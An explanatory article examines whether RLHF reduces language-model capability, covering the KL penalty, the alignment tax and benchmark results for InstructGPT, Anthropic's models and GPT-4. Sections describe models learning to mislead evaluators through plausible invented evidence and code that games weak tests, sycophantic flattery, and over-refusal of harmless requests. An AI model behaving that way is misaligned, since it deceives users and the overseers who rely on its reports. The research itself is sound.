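# Does RLHF make language models less capable, and what does the KL penalty do about it?

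## What does RLHF do to a pretrained language model, and what would count as losing capability?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers apply it to a model that has already learned to predict text, and the result is an assistant that answers a question instead of continuing the document the question might have appeared in. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a family of models trained this way, the default in its commercial service, replacing the older GPT-3.

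A language model uses the same set of numbers, its weights, for everything it does, from grammar and arithmetic to politeness. Training meant only to make the model more polite still changes those weights, so it can unintentionally damage other abilities. Developers therefore usually add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which increases as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

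### Pretraining

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a stretch of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over hundreds of billions of tokens produces a base model. To write, the model computes the probabilities for the next token, picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

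This procedure doesn't favour a helpful continuation over a useless one. OpenAI demonstrated this with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." Lecture slides from Linköping University show that GPT-3 continued with four similar requests, for the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable guess about text, since the prompt could easily appear in a list of exercises. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, similarly said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

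InstructGPT's answer was a single childlike sentence about people who went to the moon and sent back pictures for everyone to see. GPT-3 may well have held all the facts needed for this sentence, and its failure on the prompt does not show whether it did.

### The three steps of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI got from one behaviour to the other. The company hired about 40 contractors as labellers and took most of its prompts from customers who were trying out earlier models. Suppose the moon-landing prompt appears at every stage.

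In the demonstration step, labellers write good answers to about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI then trains GPT-3 on these answers, using the same next-token prediction as in pretraining. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the resulting SFT model will usually explain the moon landing when asked to.

For the comparison step, a model (mostly the SFT model) writes between four and nine different answers to the prompt, and a labeller ranks them from best to worst. Four answers give six pairs and nine give 36, so one ranking yields many comparisons. From the rankings on about 33,000 prompts OpenAI trained a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one, by minimising the average of

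−ln σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)),

where r is the reward, x the prompt and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only differences between rewards carry meaning. If one explanation of the moon landing scores 1.2 and another 0.2, the reward model predicts that a labeller would prefer the better one with probability σ(1), or about 73%.

No human looks at the answers in the reinforcement learning step. The model receives one of about 31,000 prompts and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes well-scored answers more probable. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had developed for simulated robots and video games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between sampling a batch of behaviour from the current model and updating the weights so that choices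 with better results than expected become more likely. It clips the objective so that there is no further gain from changing a choice's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, of its value when the batch was sampled. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues got an average normalised score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all, on a scale where a random policy scores 0.

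RLHF uses far less compute than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the largest SFT model and 60 for the reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues that because the procedure uses less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, it has little room to teach new abilities. It can be thought of instead as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but which were hard to bring out through prompts alone. This argument relies on the amount of training and doesn't measure its effects. It also doesn't rule out a loss of capability, because a small amount of training might be too little to build an ability but still enough to damage one.

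### Policies and the distance between them

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over answers. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible answer y a probability π(y | x), which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. GPT-3 and InstructGPT could both have written either response to the moon-landing prompt, but they assign different probabilities to each.

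This way of looking at a model makes "how much has it changed?" a question with a numerical answer. One freezes a copy of the model, usually the SFT model, and calls it the reference policy. KL divergence then measures how far the policy has moved from it:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all answers y of π(y | x) × ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

To calculate the KL divergence, we draw answers from the new policy, divide each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

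Take a prompt with only two possible answers, a short one and a long one, and let the reference policy choose each half the time. After training, the policy gives the short answer 90% of the time and the long one 10%. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Averaging over the reference policy's answers instead gives 0.511 nats for the same pair. OpenAI's RLHF averaged over the answers of the policy being trained, which it already had.

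RLHF penalises the model for this distance by subtracting the divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the reward. With β at 0.1, the shift in the example would reduce the reward by 0.037 points, so training would make the shift only if the short answers raised the learned reward by more than that. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to mitigate overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising after the real quality of the answers has stopped improving. Preserving what the model learned in pretraining is a separate goal, and whether the same penalty achieves it is an empirical question.

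The KL penalty in RLHF is separate from PPO's clipping, which compares the policy with the version of itself that produced the current batch. (Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty against that earlier version, and it did somewhat worse than clipping.) The reference policy in RLHF stays fixed for the whole run. A policy could take a thousand steps, each modest by PPO's standard, and end up very far from where it began. Only the penalty against the fixed reference penalizes the total distance.

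### When a check replaces the reward model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) samples answers and updates the policy as RLHF does, but a program computes the reward by checking each answer. The program may compare a final number with the solution to a math problem, or run code against tests.

A learned reward, unlike a check, is a noisy estimate of somebody's preference. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and in a cross-validation experiment, reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group about 70% of the time. A policy trained hard to maximise this estimate can learn to produce answers that it overrates. A check covers only what it tests, so incorrect code can still pass a weak set of tests. Checks also require tasks with a checkable result, which excludes tasks such as explaining the moon landing to a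 child.

### What "less capable" can mean

If a tuned model scores lower on a test than its base model did, it may have lost the ability. In that case, the later training has overwritten something in the weights, which researchers call forgetting, and rewording the question, adding worked examples or making repeated attempts won't bring the ability back. This is hard to establish, because failing to find a prompt that works doesn't prove that none exists.

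Alternatively, the model may still have the ability but not show it under the prompt that the testers used. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and base models need a lot of it. Ouyang and colleagues showed GPT-3 a short program and asked what one of its variables was for. In the completion they printed, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and no answer, though they report that it answers the question about half the time. To give GPT-3 a fair chance in their comparisons, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before the instruction so that the model would respond like an assistant. A comparison between a base model and a tuned one therefore depends on how much work went into prompting each.

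The clearest case of an ability that is present but hidden comes from an experiment without RLHF. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) took language models that Anthropic had tuned on Python code and gave them programming problems with and without a long prompt. The prompt was 4,600 words of invented conversations, fourteen in all, with a polite, accurate assistant. With the prompt, smaller models solved markedly fewer problems, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters solved more. The smaller models' lower scores cannot mean that they had lost an ability, because a prompt changes no weights and deleting it would have restored their performance. On Lambada, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, the same prompt lowered accuracy slightly at every size, but formatting details changed the scores much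 more. A drop of a few points after RLHF could easily be due to formatting too.

A model may also be able to do a task but decline to. It might refuse outright, for example when a chemistry exam question looks like a request for help with a poison, or it might hedge. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately, then listed several outcomes. These included the right one, the complete destruction of the pumpkin, but a strict marker might still give no credit. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused the hedging by instructing labellers to reward humility about what one knows. They saw something similar on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When the prompt allowed "I have no comment" as a reply, the RLHF models tended to give true but uninformative answers,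 while GPT-3 more often stated a falsehood with confidence. The RLHF models' behaviour counts as a loss of capability only if the scoring penalises uninformative answers more than false ones.

These cases look alike to a user because the model doesn't give the answer in any of them, but they have different remedies. A better prompt recovers a hidden ability. Rephrasing the request or training the model a little further may overcome a refusal, which is a problem for anyone relying on that refusal for safety. A lost ability has to be retrained.

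A test can also miss a loss altogether. *OpenAI's alignment plans* reports that some customers found InstructGPT significantly less creative than the pretrained models, and that OpenAI had not realised this from public benchmarks.

### What "more cooperative" means

A more cooperative model follows instructions, is useful, says true things and refuses to help with harm. This is close to the standard that Askell and colleagues set for an aligned assistant, which should be helpful, honest and harmless. Their definition of harmlessness included politely refusing to help with dangerous acts, such as building a bomb. Their definition of honesty required the model to be calibrated as well as accurate, so that it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. Ouyang and colleagues used truthfulness instead, meaning whether the model's statements about the world are correct, because they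 could not compare those statements with what the model "believes".

These aims conflict, and the early systems did not pursue all of them. OpenAI asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user while training InstructGPT, and to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The resulting models usually followed harmful instructions as well as harmless ones, and OpenAI described reliable refusal as an open research problem. InstructGPT therefore provides evidence mainly about how much capability a model loses when it is trained to follow instructions and tell the truth, and much less evidence about how much it loses when it is trained to refuse.

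### The alignment tax

Researchers call the cost of such training an alignment tax. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, an entry in the effective altruism community's online encyclopedia, defines it as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. The entry cites a 2020 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, as an early use of the term. It credits him with distinguishing two responses: getting developers to accept the tax, by persuading them or helping them coordinate, and reducing it through technical work. The tax need not be a loss of ability, and markovial and Dakara also count developers' time and extra computation. They describe two extremes as well. If there is no tax, there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, while a maximal tax makes an aligned system useless.

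Askell and colleagues measured the alignment tax on language models as the difference in test performance with and without an alignment technique. They tested the long prompt and a method that trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there. They found little tax on large models, but warned that more intensive interventions might well produce a larger one. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the term to RLHF, using it for the drops they saw on some public benchmarks. The tax also includes extra computation, but for InstructGPT this was under 2% of the computation used in pretraining, so lost ability is the part worth debating.

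Capability loss from alignment matters because, if a model gets worse at tasks people value, a developer in a competitive market has a reason to sell the less aligned version, and its rivals have a reason to follow. Ouyang and colleagues made this argument about highly capable future systems and concluded that the field needs techniques with a low alignment tax.

The strength of the incentive depends on whose tasks one counts. Academic benchmarks at the time commonly tested classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used its models for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model despite its weaker results on some academic tests. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, found this unsurprising because he thought most businesses want a safer and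 more trustworthy model once it performs well enough. The essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the large tax alignment researchers had long predicted looks increasingly unlikely.

That optimism is easiest to share when customers want what alignment provides. They want a model that follows their instructions, so they will accept one that scores a few points lower on a reading test. But when a model refuses a request, the customer doesn't get what they asked for, and a competitor's model that complies will seem more capable to them.

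## Does RLHF make models more cooperative?

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether RLHF gave customers more of what they wanted. They asked labellers to compare answers to prompts from customers whose requests had not been used in training. Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. When GPT-3 was given a prefix of worked examples that the researchers had found for it, labellers still preferred InstructGPT in 71 ± 4% of comparisons. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger.

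### What the labellers preferred

Each stage of the procedure made the answers more popular. Plain GPT-3 ranked lowest, then GPT-3 with the prefix, then the SFT model, and the models trained with reinforcement learning ranked highest. InstructGPT beat the largest SFT model in 73.4 ± 2% of comparisons, so optimising the learned reward made the answers more popular than imitating good answers alone had.

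The comparison could have favoured InstructGPT in two ways. Customers had written the prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, and many of the labellers had also produced the training data. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and with labellers who had produced none of the training data. The results barely changed. They could not remove another problem: the labellers hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted.

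To check whether any training on instructions would have done as well, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. Both models also did slightly worse than the SFT model, which had learned from only about 13,000 demonstrations. For pleasing customers, having examples that resembled their requests mattered more than having many examples.

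Labellers also found that InstructGPT kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did, and missed the point of the instruction less often. InstructGPT also followed some kinds of instructions that were rare in its training data, which was over 96% English. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote more story requests in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Ouyang and colleagues chose this prompt to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how common it was. They also noticed that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

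### Truth, toxicity and refusals

On tasks where the answer should contain only what is in the input, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The size of the improvement on TruthfulQA is less clear. The InstructGPT paper's introduction says that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but its results section calls the improvements "small but significant". Both can be true if GPT-3 rarely gave such answers. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

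OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has a cleaner comparison because it gives TruthfulQA scores for the same model before and after RLHF. The base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the version after RLHF scored far better. The model picks each answer from a list, and the wrong answers are often familiar phrases. Asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, GPT-4 after RLHF chose "yes" instead of the proverb. A base model learns to assign high probability to common phrases, so RLHF may have changed which answer the model picks more than the information it has learned. OpenAI also had not checked whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, which could have inflated the gain.

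Ouyang and colleagues measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead a model into offensive continuations. When both models were told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when both were asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic. RLHF had made the model more obedient, even to harmful instructions. On the same prompts, the SFT model was the least toxic and also the one labellers liked least, possibly because its continuations were very short or broken. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

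OpenAI explicitly trained GPT-4 on when to refuse. Besides the reward learned from human comparisons, the company used GPT-4 itself to classify the policy's answers according to a written rubric, as refusals in the desired style, evasive or rambling refusals, responses with forbidden content, or safe responses that complied. The policy earned extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing requests known to be safe. OpenAI added the second reward to counter over-refusal. An early GPT-4 gave an outline when asked how to create a bomb, yet declined to help someone find cheap cigarettes. The later version refused the bomb request and suggested places to buy the cigarettes.

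OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed company policy 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. Human labellers also preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of 5,214 user prompts. None of these results isolates the effect of RLHF, because GPT-3.5 had also been trained with RLHF, and GPT-4 had both a stronger base model and additional safety training. Users could still get around GPT-4's refusals with specially written prompts, known as jailbreaks.

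### When pleasing people isn't helping them

RLHF rewards a model for answers that people approve of, but people under time pressure tend to approve of flawed answers that are long or confident, or that agree with what they already believe. A reward model trained on their choices learns to favor the same answers. A model's learned tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

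In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse whatever they said. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A more worrying possibility is that a model learns to make wrong answers look right. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic, but in their tests on people, they told the model to deceive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether ordinary training would make a model mislead people without being told to.

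The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model received a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators experienced in reading and question answering had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program for an algorithmic problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run tests. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

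For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

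RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right, but it changed what people thought of them:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
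| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the worst case, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance. This was not due to carelessness, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, and wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

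Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on the true answer. Those models did become more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Was the experiment realistic?

Researchers dispute how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each passage in the reading task to 482 tokens. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, judged that about 86–88% of them did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so it could score only how plausible the argument sounded. In their rerun of the original set-up,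 the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version of the reading task that used general preferences. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing.

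Their results don't quite show that the missing text caused all of the misleading behaviour, as they claim. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell to around chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The new model or the added reasoning must therefore account for part of the difference. They also reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

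In the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues reply that common training software truncates text, and that companies without the computing power of the leading laboratories may well do the same. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

That is a fair description of some human evaluators, but the reading result still isn't good evidence about RLHF in general. A policy that can't see the relevant text can't learn to be more accurate, only more persuasive. The programming result is stronger evidence. Its training also cut off roughly a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but even the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward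 came from a pair of easy tests, with no reward model. The result is good evidence that training against a weak check produces work that gets past weak checks. Neither team measured how often this happens when a developer trains on careful human judgements.

### Can the alignment tax be negative?

If people prefer the tuned model by such margins, it seems odd to call its training a tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a LessWrong essay, argues that some alignment techniques make a system more capable, and offers RLHF as an early example. GPT-4 after RLHF is both better behaved and far more useful than its base model. The essay suggests that the leading laboratories all adopted RLHF because they could not compete without it, and probably not out of concern about dangerous AI. On this view, following instructions is an ability like any other, since most users can't get a contract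 summarised by a model that first needs an hour of experiments with the prompt.

InstructGPT fits this argument well. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made a model more helpful on customers' requests than a hundredfold increase in size did, and at far lower cost, so a developer who cared only about sales would want to use it.

But the same result shows that human preference measures something other than what a model can solve. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT won because it did what people asked, not because it knew more or reasoned better than a GPT-3 over 100 times its size. A better prompt, with no further training, also let GPT-3 close part of the gap with the larger InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 could follow French instructions too, when prompted more carefully. RLHF made such abilities easier to use, and none of the preference results shows a problem that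 the tuned model could solve and the base model could not.

A further difficulty with the essay's argument is that "useful" and "aligned" overlap. A model that ignores its instructions scores badly on both, so teaching it to follow them improves both. RLHF can therefore make a model more useful overall even if the refusals it teaches make the model less useful.

It is also unclear how much of the gain needed reinforcement learning. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his early work on RLHF against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI, arguing in part that the method mattered little commercially because "imitation learning works nearly as well". In the comments, he compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only text-davinci-003 had been trained with PPO, and he described the difference between them on similar tasks as real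 but modest. He thought ChatGPT would have had much the same impact if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. A commenter disagreed, arguing that good examples are hard to write and that RLHF gives finer control, such as over what a chatbot says on controversial subjects.

InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the SFT model doesn't necessarily contradict Christiano, because the two comparisons used different baselines. The SFT model imitated answers written by contractors. According to another commenter, who cited OpenAI's documentation, text-davinci-002 imitated model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, so it had already learned from human feedback without PPO. The later model may also have had different training data, so comparing it with text-davinci-002 can't show how much PPO contributed.

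Christiano defended RLHF by distinguishing between having an ability and being able to use it. He thought RLHF made AI systems more useful but did not appear to add the capabilities that bear directly on risk. He also warned that if developers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate their models for longer and then face a more abrupt change once somebody drew the abilities out. That warning makes sense only if the model has the abilities before RLHF.

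## Do test scores fall after RLHF?

Some scores fall sharply after RLHF, while others barely change or rise. The largest GPT-3 model lost almost 18 points on a reading test, although its training included a KL penalty. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on 28 exams before RLHF and 74.0% after. Early papers suggested that large models lose less than small ones, but the published GPT-3 results suggest that they lose more. Much of the disagreement seems to come from which tests researchers used and how long they trained the models.

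### What GPT-3 lost

Ouyang and colleagues ran GPT-3 and its tuned versions on public language tests. In three of them, the model reads a passage and writes short answers to questions about it. Some SQuADv2 questions can't be answered from the passage, and the model should say so. In QuAC, several questions about one passage form a conversation. DROP questions require counting or comparing, such as finding which age group in a city had the second most people.

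All three use a score called F1, which rises with the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer and the share of the reference answer's words that the model includes. The reference answer to the question about age groups is "25 to 44". A model that writes only those three words scores 100, but one that writes "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" scores 40, because nine of its twelve words are not in the reference. F1 can therefore fall when a model becomes wordier, even if its answers are just as accurate.

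The researchers scored translation from French to English with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and the other tests by accuracy. In WSC, the model names the person a pronoun refers to, and in HellaSwag it picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. In SST, it classifies text as positive or negative, and in RTE it judges whether a conclusion follows from a passage.

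The table gives the 175-billion-parameter models' few-shot scores, meaning that each prompt included a few worked examples. The PPO column is for RLHF with a KL penalty but no pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training, and this recovered most of the losses.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | Change from GPT-3 to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | −17.8 |
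| WSC (accuracy) | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | −14.4 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | −13.3 |
| QuAC (F1) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | −9.4 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | −7.5 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | −3.2 |
| SST (accuracy) | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| RTE (accuracy) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | +9.7 |

These are large losses. The 175-billion-parameter model scored lower than the untuned 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 on both SQuADv2 (58.9 for the smaller model) and translation (31.4). Chance in the choice of questions can't explain the drops in reading scores, because SQuADv2 has 11,873 questions and DROP has 9,536. WSC has only 104, so its drop amounts to 15 questions.

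In the five tests with the biggest drops, the model had to write its answer. In the other three, it chose between options, and the researchers inferred its choice from the probability it gave each one. They also cut off each written answer at the first line break. Some of the loss may therefore reflect a change in how the model writes. That can't be the whole explanation, because scores also fell on HellaSwag, where the model chooses between options, and the tuned model's written summaries overlapped more with the reference summaries than GPT-3's did.

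InstructGPT's labellers liked the answers of the plain PPO models about as much as those of the models trained with pretraining text mixed in, even though the plain models scored 18 points lower on SQuADv2. A developer who looked only at human preferences would have missed the drop in test scores.

### Do larger models lose less?

Askell and colleagues had found that a long prompt describing a polite assistant made small models worse at programming and large ones better. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, tested whether RLHF would show the same pattern. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose the better of two responses at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the worse one. The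 researchers trained preference models on these choices and used their scores as the reward for training language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

The researchers then averaged accuracy over seven tests: HellaSwag, Lambada, TriviaQA, three sets of science questions (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA), and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. RLHF lowered the average for small models, which the paper calls a severe alignment tax. For the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, the average stayed level when the prompt included worked examples and rose when it didn't (zero-shot testing). The zero-shot gains appeared on every test except TriviaQA.

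Bai and colleagues answer the question of whether alignment training compromises a large model's capabilities with "an almost-categorical no". But the zero-shot gains don't necessarily mean that the large models learned anything new. Worked examples in a prompt show a base model what kind of answer the tester wants, and RLHF may have given the model much the same information. That would explain why RLHF helped most when the prompt had no examples.

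A separate experiment on programming fits the same explanation. Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python code, gave them RLHF on ordinary conversations, and found that the models then solved more programming problems. The researchers presumed that the models had become better at following instructions in general.

GPT-3 does not follow the pattern. These are the changes in few-shot scores between GPT-3 and the plain PPO model of the same size, calculated from the results that Ouyang and colleagues published:

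| Test | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 |
| French to English (BLEU) | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.3 |
| QuAC (F1) | −4.2 | −1.2 | −9.4 |
| DROP (F1) | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 |

Size alone did not protect a model from losing points on these tests. Of the three models, the 6-billion-parameter one lost the least on all five tests and the largest, in the last column, lost the most. The largest model started with higher scores, but it also lost the biggest share of its score on SQuADv2, translation, QuAC and DROP.

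One possible reason for the difference is the size of the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of every size, partly because larger reward models were unstable, while Anthropic trained preference models as large as its largest policy. A very large policy may be able to raise its score from a much smaller reward model in ways that have little to do with better answers. Neither team tested this, which would require changing only the reward model's size and repeating the public tests.

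The choice of tests also matters. Anthropic's seven tests did not include SQuADv2, DROP, QuAC or translation, where GPT-3 lost the most. HellaSwag is the only test that both teams used to measure the tax, and their results on it disagree, but not by much. The largest GPT-3 lost 3 or 4 points, depending on whether the prompt had worked examples, while Anthropic's two largest models did better than their base models. Most of Anthropic's other tests are multiple choice. TriviaQA, the one test where the large models did not improve, requires a written answer, but so does Lambada, where they did improve.

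Bai and colleagues warn that studying only small models could mislead researchers about large ones. That seems right, since their small and large models behaved so differently. But their results do not show that large models avoid losses under every version of RLHF.

### What GPT-4's exam results can show

OpenAI made a more direct comparison for GPT-4. It tested the base model and the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including school-leaving and university entrance tests, medical questions and three exams for wine waiters. Each prompt contained solved questions with explanations, which gave the base model plenty of help with the format. Both models wrote an explanation before choosing an answer.

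OpenAI concluded from the averages of 73.7% and 74.0% that RLHF had not substantially changed the model's capability. The individual exams moved much more than the average, with 13 rising and 15 falling:

| Exam | Base model | After RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% | +13.4 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics competition) | 20.0% | 32.0% | +12.0 |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% | +10.0 |
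| MKSAP (medical knowledge) | 77.9% | 74.7% | −3.2 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% | −8.9 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% | −13.3 |

It would be easy to read this as RLHF making GPT-4 better at chemistry and worse at economics. But on an exam with 30 questions, the drop in AP Microeconomics is the difference between 27 correct answers and 23. If we treat the two models' answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is

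√(0.900 × 0.100 / 30 + 0.767 × 0.233 / 30) = 0.095,

or 9.5 percentage points. Chance alone could then easily produce differences of up to about 19 points in either direction, and the observed drop is 13.

Other results in OpenAI's report also show that these scores are unstable. Another table lists GPT-4's score on AP Microeconomics as 90.0%, the same as the base model's. That run may have included the exam's images, since the tuned model earned the top grade of 5 with images and a 4 without them. But on a chemistry olympiad exam, GPT-4 answered 38 of 60 questions correctly without images and 36 with them. The images are unlikely to have made the model worse at chemistry, so a difference of a couple of answers is probably noise.

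MKSAP is more informative because it has 1,080 questions. The score fell by 3.2 points, or about 35 answers. Under the same assumption of independence, the standard error is 1.8 points, so chance could just about explain the drop. But the two models answered the same questions, and one was trained from the other, so they probably got many of the same ones right and wrong. If exactly one model was right on fewer than about 310 questions, or 29% of the exam, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the drop. OpenAI did not publish that number. A small real loss on the medical questions is at least plausible, but it doesn't show in the average.

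The average also gives every exam the same weight, so a mathematics competition with 25 questions counts as much as MKSAP, a medical exam with 1,080. Weighting by the number of questions would give MKSAP far more influence and lower the result.

Even so, the average is useful evidence against a large general loss. The changes on the 28 exams have a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If we treat the exams as a sample of all similar exams, the standard error of the average change is 1.3 points, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 3. If RLHF had lowered GPT-4's scores on this kind of question by ten points, as it lowered GPT-3's on SQuADv2 at every model size, the drop would have been visible in this comparison.

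The comparison does not cover writing, translation or long answers, where GPT-3's losses were concentrated. OpenAI left out the exams' written sections because how it collected those answers probably favoured a model that could follow instructions. RLHF can also change a model in other ways while its accuracy score stays stable. On a subset of MMLU, RLHF made GPT-4's confidence a much poorer guide to whether its answers were right.

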